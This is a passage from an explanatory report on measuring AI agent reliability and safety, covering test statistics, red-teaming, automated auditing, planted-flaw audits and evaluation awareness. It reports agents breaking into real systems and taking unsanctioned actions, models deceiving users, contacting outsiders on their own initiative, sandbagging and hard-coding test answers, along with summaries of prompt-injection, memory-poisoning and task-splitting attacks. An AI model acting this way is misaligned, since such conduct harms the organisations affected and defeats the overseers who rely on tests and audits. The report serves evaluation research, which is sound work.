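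*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, ran each task three times. Scores were two to three times lower when a task counted only if all three runs succeeded (pass^3) than when one success was enough (pass@3). *ADIAS* (2026), a paper on designing agents automatically, tested two reduced versions of its system twice each on customer-service tasks. Both averaged 75.0 per cent, but one completed 59.4 per cent of tasks both times and the other 62.5 per cent. These percentages could come from as few as 32 tasks, which would make the difference a single task.

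### What changes the result

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates three questions: whether an agent gets the same correct result when nothing changes, whether it copes with a reworded instruction, and whether it recovers from technical faults such as a service that does not respond. An agent can do well on one and badly on another.

Rabanser and colleagues examined all three. They ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, 165 from a test of general assistants called GAIA and 26 from τ-bench. They measured the consistency of results by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, 0.36 if the agent passes it in four of five runs, and 0.04 if the agent passes it in three of five.

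Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but take them in a different order. The order can matter a great deal, because looking for a second copy of the invoices only helps prevent their loss if the agent does it before deleting them.

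The measure rewards consistent failure, so an agent that destroyed the invoices every time would get a perfect score. Five runs are also too few to estimate it well, because an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average, when its true score is 0.

Some of the variation comes from the infrastructure. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness, but results still varied. Likely causes include rounding differences in the servers' calculations, which can depend on how many requests a server is handling at once. They warn that agents may be less reliable at the higher temperatures developers often use for the best accuracy.

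The researchers also made tools fail with 20 per cent probability, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways. Most models coped well with the faults and the new formats. Surprisingly, rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. The researchers tested only some of the faults that agents encounter in use. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and say that others could give qualitatively different results.

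Telling an agent what it is permitted to do can change its conduct even more. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, and the model engaged with the company's system in about 69 per cent of the replays. When Anthropic added a notice to the system's output saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the rate fell to zero.

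### What a clean test can rule out

Zero failures in a test does not mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

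p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1 per cent, because an agent that fails once in 100 runs still has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without a failure. The bound is the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test, and the true rate may be much lower. But it shows how little a clean test rules out when many people use the product:

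| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound, with a million daily runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in its 297 scenarios. If a model attempted each scenario once, the rule gives a bound of about 1 per cent for that model. The percentages in Anthropic's replays of Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If that was the number, the zero rate under the operator's note gives a bound of about 6 per cent.

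The bound is too low if the grader misses failures. If a judge model detects a share d of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(n·d), so with 80 per cent detection, 300 runs without a flag give a bound of 1.25 per cent. The bound is also too low if the developer repeats the test until no failures appear. Suppose an agent fails in 1 per cent of runs, and after each failed test the developer makes a change that has no effect and reruns all 300 runs. The chance of at least one set without failures in ten tries is about 40 per cent. Developers should therefore report how many tests came before the one without failures.

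### The UK AISI runs

In the UK AISI tests of July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. The 95 per cent interval would be roughly 4 to 14 per cent, but that calculation assumes the runs were independent and had the same chance of going wrong, and neither assumption holds.

The chance of going wrong clearly differed between models. UK AISI attributes one of the ten runs to GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Mythos 5, the only other model involved. Intervals calculated separately for each group, with the rule of three for the group that had no incidents, look like this:

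| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4 to 14% |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1 to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 7% |

The overall rate of 8.2 per cent depends on how often the testers used each model. If they had used Mythos 5 throughout, they could have expected about 25 bad runs instead of ten. The other five models had no bad runs, but if their 44 runs were divided about equally, each model had only around nine. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent, so they cannot show that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5.

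The runs were not independent either, because later agents used what an earlier agent had left on GitHub, and a mistake in the prompt affected several runs. The intervals for Mythos 5 and for all seven models are therefore too narrow. Nobody can say by how much without knowing how the later agents would have behaved if they had found nothing there.

Simply removing this effect would be a mistake, because agents on the open internet can leave material for one another outside tests too. A company that runs thousands of agents would want to know how quickly one agent's behaviour spreads. Measuring that would take a different experiment, in which some groups of agents share an environment and others do not.

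A rate calculated from these 122 runs would also suffer from selection bias, because people would be choosing these runs for the alarming behaviour in them. UK AISI has run many other tests, and including them would probably lower the rate. The institute does not present its count as a general rate, and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

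Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At face value, the failure rate in UK AISI's runs was nearly 2,000 times as high.

The comparison is misleading because most of the 141,006 runs presumably offered no opportunity for the same failure. Anthropic reviewed runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, but the break-ins also required a scenario that led the model to a real system. Anthropic has not published how many runs met both conditions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate per opportunity.

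Adding the fourth incident and dividing by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, many from tests unrelated to hacking, gives one bad run in 69 million. In Anthropic's simulation of the scenario, where every run offered the opportunity, the rate for Mythos 5 was roughly 80 per cent. The low figures mainly reflect how rarely the situation arose, while the 80 per cent figure describes how the model tends to behave in a simulation of it.

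The numerator is uncertain as well. A first scan searched the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like, so this result cannot show how well the search finds a kind of incident that nobody has seen.

### When runs fail together

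Runs that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three incidents in 141,006 runs, with a 95 per cent interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. This count does not address whether 141,006 is the right denominator.

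Testers more often meet this problem when they run each task several times. If the runs come in groups of m, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always identical), then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 τ-bench tasks five times, which makes 130 runs for each model. With a ρ of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, they would be worth about 43 independent runs. If every task always had the same result, they would be worth only 26. To estimate an agent's performance on similar tasks, a tester learns more from new tasks than from more runs of the old ones.

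Clustered standard errors apply this idea to real data. The tester first calculates a result for each task, then bases the margin of error on how much those results vary. The method assumes that the tester knows which runs belong together and that the groups do not influence each other. In the UK AISI tests, material on GitHub connected runs that looked separate. The method also needs a reasonable number of groups. If all the runs used the same scaffold, grouping them by scaffold gives only one group, and more runs with that scaffold won't show how much another scaffold would change the result.

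### Borrowing evidence from similar models

The UK AISI table can be used to estimate a model's failure rate in two ways, but neither is satisfactory. Using the overall rate of 8.2 per cent for every model ignores the differences between them, while using only a model's own runs gives an estimate of zero for any model with nine clean runs. A hierarchical model is a compromise. It assumes that each AI model has its own failure rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, so one model's results help estimate the rates of the others.

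In a simple version, the tester adds 12 imaginary runs to each model's record, one of them bad, to represent the group average. The estimated rate for Mythos 5 falls only from 21 to 18 per cent, because its 43 real runs outweigh the 12 imaginary ones. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 3 to 4 per cent. A model with nine clean runs gets an estimate of about 5 per cent, which is more believable than zero. A full analysis uses the data to estimate how much weight the group average should get.

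This approach works if the tester has no prior reason to think that one model differs from the rest. That is a strong assumption for AI models, since a developer may train a new one specifically to avoid the failure, or in a way that makes it worse. Seven models are also too few to show how wide the common range is. The approach is better justified for tasks, because a test may contain hundreds of them. In either case, it cannot correct for runs that influenced one another.

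### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Three million clean runs usually cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller tests. A request that doesn't produce harmful output in one run may still produce it occasionally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of harmful output for every request in a test and focus on the highest probabilities, because most of the risk comes from a few requests.

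They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If p is the highest probability one would expect among n requests, then −ln p shrinks by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Here is an invented example, in which it shrinks by a fifth each time:

| Requests | Highest expected probability of harmful output |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% |
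| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.28% |

A developer could measure the first two rows and calculate the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest failure probability for any request in a set was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that used the whole distribution instead of its extreme end. An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but such a forecast can still warn a developer about a failure that never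 occurred in the test.

The method assumes that the extreme end of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the range of the test. The forecast also depends on which requests happened to be in the sample, because it uses only ten values. The method is harder to apply to agents. In most of their experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a particular sentence or word directly from the model, which takes little compute. But the only way to estimate the probability that an agent deletes "exports_old" after 5,000 steps is to run the agent many times.

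Testers can sometimes divide a rare failure into more common stages. Suppose the disk agent finds the folder in 20 per cent of runs and deletes it in 7.5 per cent of those, and one such folder in 50 is the only copy. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.2 × 0.075 × 0.02, or 0.03 per cent of runs. A few hundred runs can give rough estimates of the first two figures, and a survey of servers could supply the third. But the calculation covers only losses by this route, and it assumes that the agent is as likely to delete an only copy as a spare one.

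### The tasks a sample represents

Every calculation so far applies only to the kind of tasks that the testers sampled. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a trial release could help meet this assumption, but note that such data cannot account for changes over time.

Most agent tests do not sample from real use. Few public tests of agent safety existed, so for the joint exercise on leakage and fraud, Seah and colleagues selected suitable tasks from seven public collections, turned some chatbot questions into instructions for agents, and added ten tasks written in Kenya. For a set of 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of about 38 to 54 per cent. The interval shows how much the rate might change with another 156 tasks of the same kind, but not how it would change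 with the tasks people actually give their agents.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variations of each task and repeating the tests as conditions change. This would reduce the dependence on a fixed list, though someone still has to decide what to vary and how often each variation should appear. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so repeating its existing tests would not have shown how its models behave in one. Anthropic says it is still an open research problem to build evaluations that are representative of behaviour in deployment.

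The disk agent's tester could do better than most by drawing 300 servers at random from those her customers run today. If all 300 runs were clean, the bound of 1 per cent would apply to those customers' servers and the instructions she used. It would not cover next year's customers or instructions that nobody has written yet, and there is no known way to draw a random sample of either.

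## Red-teaming and automated auditing

A random sample of servers can show roughly how often an agent fails, but it will usually miss failures that occur only in unusual circumstances. Testers look for these failures by red-teaming, often acting as an attacker, and by automated auditing, in which one language model sets up scenarios for another and looks for unwanted behaviour.

Red-teaming and automated auditing are both searches for bad behavior, so finding some is much more informative than finding none. If 1,000 attempts to make the disk agent delete the invoices all fail, the testers have learned little unless they know how good the search was, because a poor search would fail even if the agent could be made to delete them.

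Finding a failure does not show how common it is either. An agent's overall failure rate in use is

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …,

where each w is the share of runs that take place in a particular situation and each p is the failure rate in that situation. Suppose that the agent deletes "exports_old" in 60 per cent of runs when a note says that old folders are safe to delete, and that one server in 10,000 has such a note. This situation adds 0.006 per cent to R. The true rate is at least that high, because the other situations can only add to it, but the search sets no upper limit. For that, the testers would need a random sample of real use or a failure rate for every other situation.

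The calculation changes when an attacker chooses the situation. If he can put the note on a particular company's server, the relevant figure for that company is 60 per cent rather than 0.006.

### How attackers reach an agent

A red-team test gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to send confidential files to an outside address. The hostile text can come from a malicious user's instructions or from material the agent reads while working for an honest user, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The second route, called prompt injection, is the more serious threat to most customers, because a malicious user can usually attack only their own agent, while a web page containing hostile text can affect anyone whose agent reads it.

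The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that never does anything has a rate of zero, so testers also need to measure whether the agent still completes its user's tasks. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) measures both with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security cases. In one of its attacks, the agent receives a message that another task is more important than the user's.

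That attack is fixed, meaning every agent receives essentially the same text. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and make agents easy to compare, but developers who have seen the text can train a model to ignore it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads the agent's response and adjusts the next attempt.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, built a benchmark of adaptive attacks spread over many turns. It has 644 cases in 28 environments, many of them taken from AgentDojo and other earlier benchmarks. One language model plans each attack, a second carries it out and revises it, and a third judges whether it has succeeded. There are five kinds of attack, and the success rates for three of the six agents were:

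| Attack | Source of the hostile text | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the agent over several messages | User | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking steps | User | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Gradually shifting the agent's objective | Material it reads | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Adding a harmful task to the user's own | Material it reads | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
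| Planting false entries in the agent's memory | Material it reads | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

To make sure the tasks were malicious, the researchers checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them. The same model carried out most of them when the attack took several turns, so a test of refusals would have given a very misleading picture of it. The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 69.9 per cent for GPT-5.1, but the average of its five rates is 60.2 per cent. Leaving out the fourth attack in the table gives the higher figure.

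For that fourth attack, Jiang and colleagues also tried AgentDojo's fixed message. It worked against GPT-5.1 in 2.1 per cent of cases, about a tenth of the rate for the adaptive attack. A tester who had used only the fixed message would have thought this agent was nearly immune. Against GPT-4o, the fixed message worked in 62.5 per cent of cases and the adaptive attack in 79.9 per cent, so either would have shown that the older, weaker model was vulnerable. Fixed attacks seem to become less informative as models improve.

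Neither version of the attack ever succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published percentages are consistent with 144 cases, which would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 2 per cent by the rule of three. But the bound applies only to this kind of attack by this attacker, with at most five turns. Attacks that divided a harmful task into steps succeeded against the same model 73.3 per cent of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

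Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single messages do not transfer well to longer attacks, but their own results are more mixed. A program that scans incoming material for malicious instructions cut the success rate of the fourth attack from 93.1 to 6.9 per cent for the open model Qwen-3, and from 79.9 to 12.7 per cent for GPT-4o. Against false memories, it cut the rate for Qwen-3 only from 48.0 to 41.2 per cent. Defences also need testing against attackers who know about them. Jiang and colleagues credit Nasr and colleagues with introducing such attackers in 2025, in work that bypassed defences against prompt injection.

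### How repeated attempts add up

Many attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72 per cent.

To keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 5 per cent over 25 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.2 per cent. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

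Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attack always works on a few tasks and never on the others, repeating it gains the attacker nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 72 per cent. In *AgentLAB*, success rates rose with the number of turns for every kind of attack. Extra turns helped more than extra rounds of rewording. To find out how fast the rate rises for a given agent, testers have to let the attacker keep trying, then report the cumulative success rate after each attempt.

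### Failures without an attacker

Red-teaming of this kind doesn't test for failures that nobody provoked, so an agent could resist every prompt injection and still delete "exports_old". Nobody planted instructions for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no attacker was involved when the administrator lost her invoices.

One way to search for such failures is to make the simulated user more difficult but not malicious. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) introduces StressSim, a program that does this automatically. It starts with instructions for a simulated customer, runs the conversation, and has a language model rewrite the instructions to make the agent fail more often. The customer may reveal information late or press the agent on an unresolved point, but must keep the original goal and supply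 everything the agent needs. Judge models check whether conversations follow these rules, and the researchers discard those that don't.

After a search of 20 trial conversations per task, the agents were much less dependable with the difficult simulated user than with the standard one. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 32 per cent of tasks in all four attempts with the standard user and 10 per cent with the difficult one. For Kimi K2.6, the rate fell from 32 per cent to zero. A larger search budget lowered task success further, so the results depend on the budget as well as the agent.

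StressSim's search also did not find the worst case. On another benchmark, MultiWOZ, it reduced the rate at which Gemini succeeded in all four trials from 92 to 62 per cent, but a simulated user that other researchers had written by hand, which asks for unavailable services, reduced it to 16 per cent. The judges found 98 per cent of that user's conversations valid on the first attempt, so invalid conversations do not fully explain the larger fall.

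These tests measure whether the agent completes the task. Finding deletions, lies or other unintended actions requires varying the whole situation and having someone examine what the agent does.

### How an automated audit works

Building such situations by hand is slow. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program that leaves most of the work to language models. An audit of the disk agent would go like this:

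1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of the scenario in ordinary language. It might tell the auditor to play a busy administrator whose server holds the only copy of some old invoices, and to see whether the agent asks before deleting them.
2. The auditor, a language model, writes the standing instructions for the model under test, invents some tools and sends the first message.
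3. When the tested model calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. It also writes the administrator's replies.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the beginning of the tested model's answer.
5. A judge model picks out the important passages, then uses them to score the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 scales, such as deceiving the user.
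6. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores, decides whether the behaviour is real, and revises the seed.

The judge has to quote its evidence before scoring because this made it much less likely to invent details. The researcher still has to read transcripts. Anthropic says the judge can miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless actions, and that the tool does not replace careful human review.

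The fourth step helps Petri find failures but makes it bad at estimating how often they occur. An auditor that can go back and try again is more likely to see misbehaviour than a user who has the conversation once. The scores also depend on the seeds. If a researcher added 100 seeds about gardening, the average score for deception would fall even though the model hadn't changed. For this reason, Anthropic says the absolute scores are rarely useful, but comparisons between models tested with the same seeds generally are.

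In the first published trial, Petri tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each tested model. These scores provide much less evidence than 2,775 independent runs would, because they all come from the same 111 seeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic considered concerning, mostly in extreme scenarios.

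A discovery like this is most useful when it leads to an experiment. While reading transcripts, researchers noticed models reporting their fictional employers to outsiders for wrongdoing. They then varied the scenario one factor at a time and found models did this more when they worked autonomously and when the company's leaders were involved. Some models also tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents said this was harmless. The audit had found a real tendency, but the models seemed to react partly to how the story was told, not just to wrongdoing.

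### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion program that tests for a behaviour a researcher has already identified. The program works out from a description what the behaviour would look like, then invents many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and has a judge score each run. It cannot go back and try again within a conversation. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

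This is not the rate at which the behaviour would occur in use, because Bloom designs every scenario to produce the behaviour, and a run can continue until it does or the conversation reaches its maximum length. In the formula for R, Bloom gives an average p for the situations it chooses, but the w for each situation remains unknown.

The rate also depends on which model plays the auditor. In one test, Gupta and colleagues told a model to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. With most auditors, the instruction raised the model's average score for this behaviour by about six points, but with GPT-5 as the auditor the increase was about one point. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the model barely showed the trait.

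Petri has the same problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the model under test in about 10 per cent of transcripts and made at least one faulty tool call in about 30 per cent. In earlier experiments with different instructions, o4-mini brought out much more misbehaviour than the other auditors, but in the published trial no auditor was clearly the best. Rewriting the auditor's instructions can therefore change the results of an audit even when the model under test stays the same.

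Both teams checked their judges by correlating sets of scores, where a correlation of 1 means that two sets rank the transcripts identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. When a Petri judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. In *Bloom*, the correlation with human labels on 40 transcripts was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Forty transcripts are few for 12 behaviours, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes. A judge that is too lenient throughout can also have a high correlation, as long as it gets the order right. In Petri, GPT-5 showed signs of partiality, giving OpenAI's models better scores for misalignment than other judges did.

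### Unrealistic scenarios

An auditor that invents a company's files as it goes along leaves signs that they are fake. In one Petri transcript, the messages were dated 2024, although the model under test had learned about later events in training. The simulated users also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A model that recognises such signs may behave differently from how it would in real use.

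The auditor can also cause the behaviour it is testing for. In the scenarios about wrongdoing, it sometimes asked the tested model leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know. In those cases, the test measured whether the model followed hints rather than what it would have done by itself.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a second model that reviews the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite when one looks implausible. The company also rewrote the old seeds and added 70 new ones. Together, the review and the rewritten seeds led to a median drop of 47.3 per cent in Claude models' remarks about being tested.

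After researchers changed the scenarios to make them more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts showed a likely reason, which was that some models had not noticed the tempting opportunities now that they came later in the conversation and were surrounded by routine material. A lower misbehaviour score could therefore have meant that the test had become worse at finding misbehaviour. Testers can check for this by counting how many models noticed the opportunity.

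*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism directly. A judge model saw pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and was asked which was real. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. It picked ordinary Petri audits of coding agents as the real one in 4.6 per cent of comparisons. When the auditor could use instructions, tools and code from real products, the figure rose to 32.8 per cent. The real transcripts all came from one researcher's use of a coding agent, so they were not a broad sample of real work.

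The extra realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated in these audits. This is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits, but the result covers only one model, one kind of behaviour and 50 audits with each set-up. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that giving an auditor a tool that generates convincing single messages did not make its whole conversations more convincing.

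*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the third version of Petri came out in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. Bloom is now part of Petri. An add-on called Dish lets the auditor test a model inside the scaffold that customers use. According to Meridian Labs, the scaffold supplies its own instructions and tools, and the auditor interacts with it as a person would. This should considerably improve tests of agents, whose behaviour depends partly on the scaffold. Anthropic says the move to Meridian Labs will help people see Petri's results as neutral. Neutrality matters because companies use these tools on each other's products. In 2025, for example, Anthropic used an earlier auditing agent to produce thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models.

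### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

When an audit finds no flaws, the tester needs to know how likely it was to find one if it existed. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's flaws, so researchers train a known flaw into a model and count how often auditors find it.

In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams of people investigated a model that the researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three teams found the objective. Such an exercise is hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot search for it again, so researchers began using AI agents to investigate the same model. A summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports a 13 per cent success rate for an agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools to examine the model's internals.

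*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind. The researchers trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each copy learned its behaviour either from example conversations that showed it or from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

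The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined a model at some length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if a judge decided that one of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools:

| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
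| Many automatically written openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many automatically written prompts for the model to play the user | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because if an auditor reported ten suspicions about a real model, someone else would have to rule out at least nine of them. All 56 models also had a planted flaw, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

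The success rates do make it possible to say what a fruitless search is worth. Let h be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden flaw, and d the chance that the audit finds a flaw that is there. If the audit finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

h(1 − d) / (1 − hd).

Suppose that a tester starts by thinking that a flaw is as likely as not:

| Chance of finding an existing flaw | Probability of a flaw after finding nothing |
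|---|---|
| 22.2% (average for the hardest type of model in *AuditBench*) | 44% |
| 35.5% (chat only) | 39% |
| 58.0% (the best tool) | 30% |
| 95% (invented, for comparison) | 5% |

Even the best tool in the benchmark would leave a 30 per cent chance that the model had a flaw.

Repeating the audit would mostly find the obvious flaws again, because the chance of success varied greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one of the models. On average, five audits would therefore find the flaw less often than the 89 per cent expected if each had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success. A different tool can help more. The Petri transcripts lowered the overall success rate, but they raised the number of runs in which the investigator found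 a tendency to agree with mistaken users from 17 to 41 of 64.

### What access to a model's internals adds

All the tools in the table of success rates test a model from outside, by sending it text and reading what it writes. Other tools examine or change the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks the activations down into features that people can label, such as "criticism of government". Steering adds numbers to the activations to push the model towards a trait such as honesty.

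In the 2025 work with investigator agents, tools of this kind and the ability to search the training data were key to finding the hidden objective. The results in *AuditBench* are less favourable. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, because models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued these false leads.

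Internal tools look more useful in individual cases. On the model with the hidden scepticism about AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about regulation, and the success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Another internal tool, a model that describes activations in words, raised it to 14 in 16, but two of the external tools reached 15.

The investigator caused some of the failures. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have made the connection. *AuditBench* is therefore better evidence of what Claude Haiku 4.5 could do with these tools in early 2026 than of what the activations contain.

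*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team tried to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access from outside was not enough to identify them. Several methods that use the models' internals looked promising after the researchers knew which models were underperforming, but the researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game. They also could not estimate a detection rate with only ten models and one team of auditors.

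### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

A flaw that researchers train into a model in a few hours may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this objection to their own benchmark, citing work by Minder and colleagues. That work shows that such narrow training changes a small part of the model in a way people can interpret, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely.

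Their results support the objection indirectly. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. If the way researchers plant a flaw can more than halve the success rate, there is little reason to expect natural flaws to match either figure. The best tool asked models to continue a piece of text, which worked especially well on those that had learned from documents, perhaps partly because the task resembled their training.

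But planted flaws can also be harder to find. Researchers had trained these models to hide what they were doing, whereas many natural flaws are easy to see. *Bloom*, an automated auditor, found a natural flaw while Gupta and colleagues were using it to look for artificial ones. They instructed models to show ten different quirks and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, it found no difference, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they saw that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

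So the objection shows that nobody knows what share of natural flaws audits miss, not that they miss most of them. Success rates from planted flaws are safer to use for choosing between tools than for putting a number into the formula above. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on many kinds of model, because a tool that works on a single kind may give false confidence.

Auditing is known to have missed at least one serious problem. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it did not foresee the break-ins during Irregular's tests. When Anthropic later simulated the situation, Mythos 5 behaved similarly most of the time, so the behaviour was easy to find for anyone who had thought of the scenario. Petri still relies on people to think of scenarios. Anthropic says that models are good at producing variations on a seed but poor at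 inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

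## Agents that can tell they are being tested

A test predicts how an agent will behave in use only if the agent behaves the same way whether it thinks it is being tested or doing real work. If an agent that manages disk space leaves the folder "exports_old" alone because it suspects it is being tested, it might still delete that folder on a customer's server.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) use "aware" only to describe what a model's responses suggest, not to mean anything like human awareness.

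The resulting error can be written down exactly. Let b be the share of test runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, and c the share of real runs in which it believes this by mistake. Let t be its failure rate when it believes it is in a test, and r its failure rate when it believes the work is real. The test then measures b·t + (1 − b)·r, while the failure rate in use is c·t + (1 − c)·r. The difference between the two is

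rate in use − rate in test = (b − c)(r − t).

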